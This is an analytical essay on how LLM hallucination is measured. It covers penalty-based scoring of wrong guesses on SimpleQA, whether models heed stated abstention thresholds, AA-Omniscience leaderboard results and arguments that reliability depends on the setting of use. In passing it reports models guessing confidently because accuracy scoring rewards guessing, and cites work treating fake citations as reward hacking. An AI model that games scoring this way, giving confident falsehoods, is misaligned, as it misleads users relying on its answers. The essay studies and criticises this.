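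The older model's lead came entirely from guessing. Abstaining also seems to have been reasonable for GPT-5-mini. Guessing added 5.8 percentage points of correct answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones, so only about one in ten of the extra answers was right. With any penalty above roughly a tenth of a point per wrong answer, those guesses would have lost more points than they gained.

### The experiment with four frontier models

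In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether a different marking scheme would change which system a developer prefers. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model answered the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with and without a safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise, it says "I don't know".

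The table gives the average score per question, first without the check and then with it.

| Model | Closed rubric, L = 0 (accuracy) | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
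| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With a closed rubric, the check cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would leave the check out. Under the open rubric with L = 1, where the score is correct answers minus wrong ones, the check raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55. Wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to about 9%, so the check lost 10 correct answers per hundred questions but avoided 19 wrong ones.

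With a penalty of L = 1, the check improves every model's score even under the closed rubric, so an evaluator could reverse the developer's choice without telling the models about the penalty. Even without the check, stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, presumably because the models abstained more when they were told that errors would lower their scores.

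Kalai and colleagues also report that under open rubrics the safeguard helps even when there is no penalty (L = 0). They used a slightly different safeguard in that case, because abstaining earns nothing. The model instead picked the better of its two answers, which gained only one or two points per hundred questions.

The experiment shows which version of a model scores higher under each marking scheme on short factual questions. It does not show that developers would act on the new scores, or that a model that scores better when wrong answers are penalised makes fewer errors in real use.

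### Whether models act on a stated penalty

An open rubric works as intended only if models adjust to it. In the SimpleQA experiment, with one exception, the four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

Other researchers found that models responded less to announced penalties, or not at all. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 frontier models school mathematics, medical and graduate-level science questions and announced penalties of up to 100 points. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% likely to be right. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. The two experiments used different questions, models and wording, and it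 is hard to say which difference explains the gap in results. Models may be better at detecting that they can't recall a fact than that their reasoning has gone wrong.

The wording of the prompt can matter far more than the size of the penalty. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models with the rule from the SimpleQA experiment. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. After Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. But with that line added, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. These models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models, and Moon found a similarly weak response to the threshold in eight others of up to 32 billion. An evaluator who saw only the 91% figure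 might conclude that the models were responding to the penalty, when they were responding to the option to reply "I abstain".

A company that deploys an assistant with the instruction "answer only if you are 90% sure" can't assume that the assistant will follow it. To check, the company would have to vary the number and see whether the answers change.

Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model. After the model answered, a separate prompt asked it whether its answer was correct, and software converted its response into a probability and withheld any answer below the threshold. The system did answer less often as the threshold rose, answering 46% of questions at 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But Moon had to set up the conversion using questions with known answers, and it did not always work on a new set. When it was set up on one collection of trivia questions and applied to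 another, the system scored worse at the 75% threshold than if it had never answered.

Training on penalties has a stronger effect than announcing them. Mohamadi and colleagues trained small models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a deduction for a wrong answer. On competition mathematics, a deduction of 1 point cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and reduced correct answers by only about one percentage point. A deduction of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on about a third of the problems. The preprint had suggested that a single model might be best at every threshold if the prompt states the threshold. But in these experiments, a single model trained to read the penalty from its prompt responded only weakly to it and did worse than models trained for one penalty each.

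### Objections to the proposal

The claim that accuracy benchmarks cause hallucination to persist is harder to test than the arithmetic behind it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's lack of knowledge and its incentive to guess, without separating them by experiment. Accuracy scoring clearly rewards guessing, but how far developers respond to that incentive is much less clear. OpenAI, at least, was willing to release GPT-5-mini, which was slightly less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA but made far fewer errors.

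Developers may also have a commercial reason to prefer confident models. Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* quotes Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, who thinks users would soon abandon a chatbot that admitted ignorance 30% of the time. This is only a prediction, and lawyers or pharmacists may well accept such answers more readily than casual users. But if Xing is right about most users, leaderboards that penalise wrong guesses would remove only one of the incentives to guess.

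Better search tools can push accuracy towards 100%, but Kalai and colleagues argue that search won't eliminate the problem, because some questions will always lack an available answer, such as the birthday of someone who never made it public. When a search finds nothing, scoring by accuracy still rewards a guess.

A more direct objection is that real users seldom tell a model how heavily a wrong answer counts against it. Kalai and colleagues concede this and say that closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use in this respect. They add that a closed test, marked by how serious each error would be in practice, could measure whether a model can estimate the stakes without being told, though that seriousness is hard to assess. This ability may matter more to the public than following a stated penalty. A business is better placed to use open rubrics because it can put a threshold in its assistant's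 instructions, but it then depends on the assistant following it.

The right penalty also varies with the use. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does little harm. Overstating how many people a lift can carry could injure someone, while understating it would only be a nuisance. No single L fits all three errors. In the preprint, OpenAI's researchers agree that a penalty would ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical for a general benchmark. They propose stating the penalty, so that the marking is fair even if the penalty is arbitrary, and testing each model at several penalties.

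This is a reasonable answer for people who design benchmarks, but a published score at one penalty would not be enough for a buyer to choose a model. A model could lead at L = 1 and trail at L = 9, so the buyer would need to know which penalty better reflects the harm errors do in their own business.

Many useful replies fit none of the three classes of correct, wrong and abstained. An assistant might hedge a guess, leave out a detail it is unsure of, or ask what the user means. Kalai and colleagues accept that their three classes are crude and hope that later tests will handle hedging. They argue that three classes are at least better than two, because the third leaves room for "I don't know".

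Asking for a numerical confidence with each answer would not solve this by itself. Humanity's Last Exam does so, and measures how well the stated confidence matches the results. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would get a perfect score on that measure. Its users would still get only false answers, and would be misled if they overlooked the percentages.

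## The view that reliability can only be judged in the setting of use

Holders of the first two views both assume that truthfulness is a trait of the model that stays the same from the test to the workplace. Holders of a third view reject this assumption. They argue that the rate of false statements is a property of the system, its users and their task together, so no general score can provide it, whether or not the score penalises wrong guesses.

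*A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* describes measurement as finding the amount of a concept in a population of instances. For hallucination, the concept is a false statement, each reply is an instance, and the population might be every reply a tax office's assistant gives to callers' questions in a year. A test on other questions measures a different quantity, even if the model is the same. NIST defines a product's context as a combination of users, goals, tasks, resources and environments, any of which can differ between buyers.

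### What a score is evidence for

In psychology and education, a test is valid to the extent that evidence supports the way people interpret and use its scores. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, apply this idea to AI and stress that the same score can support one claim and not another. Solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a system can solve textbook linear algebra problems, but poor evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert. Similarly, a good result on SimpleQA supports a claim about other short factual questions much better than a claim about an insurer's assistant.

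Figures collected in real use need the same scrutiny. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which uses automated driving as its main example, evaluators should state which claim a measurement supports, and under which conditions and assumptions. For instance, few complaints about a chatbot may mean that it makes few errors or that customers don't notice them.

Public benchmarks often use questions unlike the ones people ask at work. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and at least 27% took some of their questions from whatever data was easily available. This can bias a benchmark in ways that are hard to spot. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics competition, bars calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep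 the arithmetic simple. A model that does well on AIME problems may still fail when the numbers are larger.

The largest recent comparison of benchmarks gives some support to both sides. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The rankings on capability tests mostly agreed, even between tests of different skills such as knowledge and reasoning, as the general-capability argument predicts. Rankings on safety tests often disagreed, even between two tests of the same concept, such as bias. The researchers suggest that safety rankings may disagree because the concepts themselves can depend on the task, the user, the environment and the standard that people apply.

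Desai and colleagues did not include hallucination among the eleven concepts they compared. If it behaves like knowledge, a general score will often be enough to rank models, but if it behaves more like bias, a buyer will need a test close to the intended use. Hallucination probably resembles both, since a model avoids falsehoods partly by knowing more and partly by declining to guess.

Cases where good scores came before bad results show that a high score does not guarantee a low error rate. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) lists 28 of them. In one, a hospital warning system missed 67% of sepsis cases despite strong internal validation, though it was a conventional prediction model, not a language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers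 in real use. These cases don't show how often the higher-scoring of two systems turns out worse, because nobody collected the cases where the score was a good guide.

### Doctors, newsrooms and the public

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) argue in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* that specialists should be involved in testing from the start, because researchers who don't know a field can't tell which questions matter in it. They also want tests that any team can rerun, with public questions, code and scores.

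Their case study used 64 questions about American voting procedures and medical diagnoses. A political consultant and a physician supplied expert answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the same questions. An automated tool then gave every answer 12 scores, including a total meant to reflect the risk of hallucination, where lower is better. On voting, the expert scored 9.2 and the model 11.0. On medicine, the physician scored considerably worse than the model. His answers cited nothing, and when the researchers pressed him on what he would cite if he had to, he replied "med school". His answers also rated three times as high for density of factual claims, which the tool counted against him.

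The study shows that a scoring rule can seem sound in one field and fail in another, and that it may take a specialist to explain why. But it relied on one physician and a model that was already old, and it is weak evidence against benchmarks such as SimpleQA, whose graders don't count claims or citations. Part of the wider argument is also out of date. Norman and colleagues wrote that hallucination was rising in the newest reasoning models, which fitted o3, but gpt-5-thinking reversed the trend within months.

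The Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) recommends that newsrooms run their own "fail tests" built around the tasks editors care about most. OpenAI had promoted GPT-5's improved visual reasoning, and in CJR's tests the model was slightly better at working out when, where and by whom a photo was taken. But when the investigative group Bellingcat tested it on a task that sounds almost identical, working out locations from images, it did significantly worse than the older o4-mini-high. Different teams ran the two tests, and CJR gives no figures, so the comparison is an illustration more than a measurement.

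Even one newsroom may need several standards. *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (Li, Hagar and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with 23 journalism practitioners. Some would accept lower accuracy in a tool for staff than in one for the public. Participants cared about length and engagement in summaries that readers see, but bias and attribution mattered more in summaries that reporters work from. Participants were less likely to believe a published score that came without such details.

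Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, is building an AI benchmark for the general public. Its paper *A benchmark for AI to build trust* argues that people now rely on chatbots for information that shapes their lives, so the quality of the answers matters to the public as much as the accuracy of broadcasters does. Full Fact wants people's trust to rest on evidence, not marketing. Its staff put the same questions to leading models every day and judge the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

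For some of these questions, whether an answer is true can depend on the user's situation. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the project's first report, found that several models gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Such an answer may be correct for someone in England and false for someone in Scotland. But the charity mainly argues for independent evaluation, because it thinks AI companies should not assess their own systems, and a supporter of general benchmarks could agree with that.

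### Expected harm per query

A formula makes the third view more precise. Sort the queries that a system receives into kinds, such as opening hours, refunds and drug doses. Then

expected harm per query = Σ w × e × (1 − d) × c,

where Σ means adding up the results for every kind of query, and each kind has its own four values:

- w is its share of the traffic. The shares add up to 1.
- e is the error rate, the chance that a reply to such a query contains a false statement.
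- d is discoverability, the chance that someone notices the error before it does harm. The chance that nobody does is 1 − d.
- c is the consequence, the average cost of an error that nobody catches in time.

The terms multiply because each is conditional on the ones before it. A query is of a certain kind with probability w, the reply to it is wrong with probability e, and the error goes unnoticed with probability 1 − d and then causes harm c on average. So d has to be the probability of noticing the errors that this particular system makes. If a better model no longer makes the obvious mistakes but still makes the subtle ones, both e and d fall, and harm falls proportionally less than the error rate.

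At most, a benchmark estimates e, and only for its own mix of questions. If v is the share of each kind of question in the benchmark, its overall error rate is Σ v × e, while the deployer needs Σ w × e. The difference, Σ (w − v) × e, is zero if the two mixes match or if the system errs equally often on every kind of question. If a benchmark publishes results by subject, a deployer can replace its shares with their own. This corrects the mix, but the error rates still come from a bare model working under the benchmark's instructions. A leaderboard that gives only accuracy is less informative, because accuracy sets only an upper limit on wrong answers.

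Retrieval and domain mainly affect e. Retrieved documents can supply a fact the model lacks or cause an error with an outdated one, and a model may have learned much more about one field than another. Both can also affect the other terms, for example when a link to a source makes an error easier to catch.

Measuring d and c requires other methods. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, make a similar division for misinformation. Evaluators can judge accuracy from a model's output, but they have to study people to learn whether anyone would believe a falsehood, and the surrounding system to learn how it would spread. According to figures the paper cites, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023 took account of how people interact with the system.

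The formula also shows where the second and third views differ. The error penalty L corresponds to (1 − d) × c relative to the value of a correct answer, so a single L can't suit every kind of query.

Harm is only one part of a decision to deploy, since a system that never answers is harmless by this formula but useless. Mondal and Bhardwaj would instead measure how much a system changes what its users can achieve over time, including any skills they lose by relying on it. This is closer to what a buyer wants to know, but much harder to measure.

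### Objections to local testing

Testing each use separately is expensive. Norman and colleagues estimate that expert advice costs several hundred dollars an hour, and concede that questions written for one field are unlikely to help even in a neighbouring one. But they argue that many teams can share expert questions and reuse them on every new model. That argument is more persuasive for anatomy than for voting rules or tax rates, which change often.

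Participants in the journalism workshop also worried that AI companies would train on any test data they published, and many preferred a "cookbook", a common method that each newsroom could apply to its own material. Li and colleagues built a prototype cookbook with three worked examples, each based on a published news story and the data behind it. Users can change the prompt and the models, and see a rough estimate of the cost.

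A cookbook makes local tests easier to build, but nobody will build a test for every use. Salaudeen and colleagues call that goal intractable and would rather work out which narrower claims existing scores can support. They also concede to the first view that methods which raise scores on several benchmarks tend to improve results on new tasks.

Local tests are usually small as well. If a newsroom checks 200 answers and finds 6 errors, it has measured a rate of 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. Bean and colleagues point out that a small, well-chosen set of questions can be more valid than a large one. That is true, but careful selection does not remove the noise. A local test of this size can expose a system that is clearly unfit, and it will often fail to separate two good ones. (Size alone doesn't make public benchmarks careful about noise either. Only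 16% of those in the review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.)

If every organisation writes its own test, outsiders can't compare the results. This may not matter to a buyer, which can run all the candidates through the same local test. Regulators and the public need common tests, but these can test complete applications instead of bare models. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a NIST pilot that evaluated seven such applications from five organisations in three shared scenarios, one of them a meal planner.

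A manager who has already chosen a product may pick easy questions to justify the choice. Developers can be selective too when reporting results on public benchmarks. CJR cites a study of the ChatBot Arena leaderboard, which found that OpenAI, Meta, Google and others privately tested many versions of their models and released only the best scores. A buyer can guard against this bias by having someone with no stake in the purchase choose and mark the cases. Publishing the questions and reference answers, as Full Fact does, lets outsiders check the marking, but it also lets developers train their models on them.

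Many organisations lack the experts to write and mark a test, and may not agree on who counts as an expert. The journalists variously suggested editors, lawyers and the audience. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for evaluations like its pilot. The manual helps with procedure but can't replace expert judgement. I think the objection partly undermines itself, though, because an organisation with nobody able to mark the answers probably has nobody able to notice errors in use either. Its d is low, so it has more reason than most to find outside help before deploying a system.

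The evidence that most complicates the third view comes from practitioners who have tried local testing. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners in the United States for *More than Marketing*. In product and policy work, the practitioners often found that even in-house benchmarks built for a specific task were inadequate for important decisions. Internal evaluations did close part of the gap between test and use, but a local test can still have vague goals or unrealistic cases.

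### Where the three views make different predictions

Few holders of these views have stated their predictions this sharply, but each view implies an answer on the following points.

| Point | Better scores mean fewer falsehoods | Tests should penalise wrong guesses | Only the setting can show reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and wrong answers on the same test | More accurate models give fewer wrong answers | Accuracy is a poor guide, because models differ in how often they abstain | Either result is possible, and neither settles what happens in use |
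| Adding retrieval | The order of models mostly stays the same | Models that tend to guess still do so when a search finds nothing | The order depends on the documents and the search tool |
| Moving to another domain | The order mostly stays the same | A model that abstains when unsure does so in other fields too | The order often changes |
| Chance that someone notices an error | Similar for all systems, so fewer errors mean less harm | Higher when a model admits doubt than when it guesses confidently | Can differ enough to make the system with fewer errors more harmful |
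| Cost of an error | The most capable model is the safest at any cost | The best model changes with the size of the penalty | The best model depends on which queries its errors fall on |
| Best forecast of errors in use | A general capability score | A score that penalises wrong guesses | A test of the whole system on cases from its own setting |

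## What leaderboards show about accuracy and wrong answers

The three views first disagree about whether more accurate models give fewer wrong answers on the same questions. AA-Omniscience is a good place to check, because Artificial Analysis measures both accuracy and wrong answers for dozens of models under identical instructions.

### How AA-Omniscience works

The first version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent running on GPT-5 drafted them from official documentation and other authoritative sources, then revised or dropped the ambiguous ones. For example, it narrowed a question about which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law by specifying that the Privy Council decided the case in 2020. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge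 that the wording may suit GPT-5 and related models.

AA-Omniscience also used test results from many developers' models to keep its question set hard. Only a specialist would know most of the answers, so error rates should be far higher on it than on a company's routine queries.

Each model answers from memory. The instructions are to give only the answer and to abstain rather than answer wrongly. The prompt doesn't include the number of points lost for a wrong answer, so it discloses only part of the scoring rubric.

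Another model grades the answers. Jackson and colleagues first used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose grades matched those of human graders more closely than the grades from the three alternatives they tried. The grader's instructions are fairly lenient towards hedging. One of their examples of an abstention is a response stating that the model doesn't know who devised a thought experiment and then suggesting two names, one of them right.

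A model that abstained on every question would have a net score of 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the paper. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions.

### The results of November 2025

xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy in the paper, at 39%. Their conditional hallucination rates, the share of wrong answers among the questions they failed to answer correctly, were 64% and 81%. Each model failed on 61% of the questions, so Grok 4 gave wrong answers to about 39% of all questions (0.61 × 0.64) and GPT-5 to about 49% (0.61 × 0.81). A buyer who looked only at accuracy would have seen a tie between two models that were ten wrong answers apart on every hundred questions.

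Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate, at 36%, but got about 31% of questions wrong and had the highest net score, 4.8. The smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% right and about 22% wrong, less than half GPT-5's wrong-answer rate.

General capability did not reliably predict net scores either. Jackson and colleagues compared net scores with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at that time combined ten other tests. MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but had poor net scores because they guessed so often. Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B ranked below the newest models on most tests but had one of the better net scores. Its caution does not seem limited to this benchmark, since Bang and colleagues had found that the model refused more than half of their Wikipedia questions.

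Among models whose size is public, larger ones tended to be more accurate, but they did not consistently have lower conditional hallucination rates. The model with the highest net score also varied by subject. It was Claude 4.1 Opus in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science.

### The argument over GPT-5.5

The most public dispute about these measures followed the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported that the model had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, 57%, but also one of the highest conditional hallucination rates, 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 17% for Grok 4.20. The Decoder wrote that GPT-5.5 looked more like a step backward than forward in admitting uncertainty when it should.

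That fairly describes how the model behaves on questions it can't answer correctly. But GPT-5.5 failed on only 43% of the questions, so its wrong-answer rate was 0.43 × 0.86, or about 37%, compared with GPT-5's 49%. It guessed slightly more readily than GPT-5 but gave fewer wrong answers because it could answer more of the questions correctly.

The comparison with Claude Opus 4.7 is less flattering. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* gives net scores of 20 for GPT-5.5, 26 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A model's accuracy follows from its net score and its conditional hallucination rate. With A for accuracy, h for the conditional rate and n for the net score divided by 100,

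n = A − h × (1 − A), and therefore A = (n + h) / (1 + h).

For Claude Opus 4.7, this gives an accuracy of (0.26 + 0.36) / 1.36, or about 46%, and a wrong-answer rate of about 20%. GPT-5.5 therefore gave about 11 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones per hundred questions. GPT-5.5 would be the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about two thirds as much harm as a correct answer does good.

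In an online discussion of such results, a commenter who wrote as a member of OpenAI's staff offered several defences of GPT-5.5 and admitted that they were biased. Some are stronger than others:

- The test has no web search, which OpenAI trains its models to use. This is true, and it limits what the result says about ChatGPT, though not about GPT-5.5 used without search.
- The test does not reward a model for saying that it thinks the answer is X but isn't sure. This is mostly right. The grader accepts some hedged replies as abstentions, but they earn nothing, and a model told to give only the answer has little room to hedge.
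- Models that ask clarifying questions do better, even if they would hallucinate once they had the clarification. The grader does count a request for more context as an abstention. However, Jackson and colleagues revised the questions to contain all the context needed, so such requests should seldom be justified.
- GPT-5.5 improved on OpenAI's own test, built from ChatGPT prompts that had previously led to hallucinations. This is weak evidence, because such tests favour newer models.
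- Users should check anything important if the rate is above 1%, whether it is 30% or 70%. This is sensible advice to a user, but a poor reason for a buyer to ignore the difference. If someone checks every answer, GPT-5.5 gives them nearly twice as many errors to catch as Claude Opus 4.7, and they will presumably miss some.

### How closely accuracy and wrong answers go together

The table ranks seven models by accuracy on the original 6,000 questions. The wrong-answer rates, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7, and the net scores of Grok 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku are calculated from the published figures. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

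| Model | Accuracy | Wrong-answer rate | Conditional hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 41% | 88% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 36% | 26 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |

The models rank in a different order on each measure. GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy, Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest conditional hallucination rate, and Claude Opus 4.7 has both the fewest wrong answers and the highest net score.

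A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1. For these seven models, the correlation between accuracy and the wrong-answer rate is about 0.4, so the more accurate models tended to give slightly more wrong answers. Without Claude 4.5 Haiku, it is almost exactly zero. The correlation between accuracy and the conditional hallucination rate is about 0.7, or 0.5 without Haiku. The correlation between accuracy and the net score is about 0.7 with or without Haiku, partly because accuracy is one of the net score's two components.

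These coefficients deserve little weight. They cover only seven models, which are included because someone found their results worth writing about, often because accuracy and hallucination diverged. Artificial Analysis also changed the grader between the November and April results. The numbers are enough to reject the idea that accuracy reliably ranks models by their wrong answers, but a full set of models might show a moderate relationship in either direction.

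Within each company's own models, by contrast, wrong answers fell as accuracy rose. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 18 points and wrong answers fell by about 12. From Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude Opus 4.7, accuracy rose by about 10 points and wrong answers fell by about 11. Google's case is the clearest because the conditional hallucination rate stayed at 88% from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. Jackson and colleagues placed Gemini 2.5 Pro third on accuracy, behind two models at 39%, so it must have answered more than half of all questions wrongly. Gemini 3 Pro answered about 41% wrongly, and the drop was due to its higher accuracy.

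So the first view is mostly right about upgrades, because greater knowledge reduces the number of wrong answers if the model's tendency to guess stays roughly the same. There are exceptions, such as the step from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. The view is mostly wrong about choosing between developers, because the tendency to guess varies so much between their models that it can outweigh a large difference in knowledge.

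### The current leaderboard

Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark with version 1.1 in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions, half as many as before. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna has been the grader since August. The company removed questions that were too easy to show differences between current models, so most models score lower than on the old version even though the models have not changed.

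Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also compares scores on the public and private questions. Models trained on the public questions would score noticeably higher on them than on the private ones. Across 86 models, the two sets of net scores have a correlation of 0.991 and differ by 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that developers trained their models on the public ones.

Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting, Max, has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67) on the board. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives its wrong-answer rate, about 12%. It didn't answer 21% of the questions correctly, so its conditional hallucination rate, the share of those questions on which it gave a wrong answer, is 12 / 21, or about 57%. Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

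Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest conditional hallucination rates, both 4%. Their wrong-answer rates can therefore be at most 4%, or 4.5% allowing for rounding, even if they got nothing right, and would be lower with higher accuracy. Fable 5.2, at different settings, has the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64. Neither Gemini model can have a higher net score than that, so by the formula above, neither can have an accuracy of more than about 66%.

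| Measure | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Gemini 4 Carbon (Medium) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% | at most 66% | Fable |
| Net score | 67 | at most 64 | Fable |
| Wrong-answer rate | about 12% | at most 4.5% | Gemini |
| Conditional hallucination rate | about 57% | 4% | Gemini |

Fable 5.2 gives more than twice as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon, but also at least 13 more correct answers per hundred questions. Fable would rank first on a leaderboard that used either accuracy or net score, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer. Penalising wrong answers therefore does not always change the winner.

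LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, ranks third on the conditional hallucination rate, at 8%. A model can do well on this measure while being of little use. For instance, if LFM3-1.7B got 5% of the questions right, it would get about 7.6% wrong, so most of its answers would be false.

### What the conditional hallucination rate is good for

The one advantage of the conditional hallucination rate is that easy questions barely affect it. Suppose a model gets 3,600 of 6,000 questions right, gets 1,200 wrong and abstains on the other 1,200. Its accuracy is 60%, its wrong-answer rate 20% and its conditional hallucination rate 50%. If the evaluator deletes 3,000 questions that the model got right, the model's accuracy drops to 20% and its wrong-answer rate doubles to 40%, but its conditional hallucination rate stays at 50%.

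This makes it the most promising of the four measures to apply to a new set of questions. A deployer could estimate its share of wrong replies by multiplying this measure by the share of its own questions that the model fails to answer correctly. If Fable 5.2 failed on 5% of a company's routine queries and still guessed wrongly on 57% of those, about 3% of its replies would be wrong. This assumes that the model guesses as readily on easier questions and under the company's instructions as it did on the test, which the company would have to check.

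The measure can also get worse when a model improves. If Fable 5.2 gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and gives no full answer to the other 9, its conditional hallucination rate is 57% (12 of 21). If it then learned to answer one of those 9 correctly, the rate would rise to 60% (12 of 20), even though it gave no new wrong answers.

This also affects the overall ranking. Artificial Analysis now includes AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for 1 minus the conditional hallucination rate. In this example, the extra correct answer would add 0.10 points to the index for accuracy and subtract 0.14 for hallucination, a small net loss of about 0.04 points for a correct answer. Using the wrong-answer rate instead of the conditional hallucination rate would avoid this.

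### Whether hallucination tests agree with one another

If a tendency to guess is a trait of the model, the same models should show it on different tests. SimpleQA is the closest comparison, since it also consists of short factual questions without sources. In the February 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues, each model's conditional hallucination rate can be calculated from its accuracy and its score with a penalty of 1. The figures below are for the closed rubric, without the added safeguard.

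| Model | Accuracy, SimpleQA | Accuracy, AA-Omniscience | Conditional rate, SimpleQA | Conditional rate, AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 53% | 97% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 39% | 86% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 39% | 92% | 64% |
| Claude Opus (4.5 on SimpleQA, 4.1 on AA-Omniscience) | 37% | 36% | 48% | 48% |

The models ranked in the same order on accuracy in both tests, including the tie between GPT-5 and Grok 4. In both, Gemini 3 Pro guessed most readily and Claude least. Grok 4 guessed more than GPT-5 on SimpleQA but much less on AA-Omniscience. The instructions may explain this difference, because only the AA-Omniscience prompt included a statement that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. In the SimpleQA experiment, Grok 4's score improved more than any other model's when the prompt specified a penalty of 1.

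Agreement is much weaker when the task changes. In *Hunt Instead of Wait*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models a database and tools for querying it, and told them to analyse one patient, company or fitness-tracker wearer without giving them a specific question to answer. Their benchmark, DDR-Bench, measures accuracy as the share of facts on a checklist that a model's findings support. To measure hallucination, the researchers checked 1,850 findings from ten models for facts that were true but that the model could not have inferred from the data it had seen. For example, one model attributed a change in a company's finances to an acquisition that the database did not mention.

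The correlation between accuracy and hallucination was between −0.05 and 0.13 on the three databases, and about 0.15 when the models' scores were averaged over all three. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7, so these results don't establish that the two are unrelated. DDR-Bench also measures a different failure from AA-Omniscience. It counts a true statement as a hallucination if the data doesn't support it, while AA-Omniscience would count the same statement as a correct answer.

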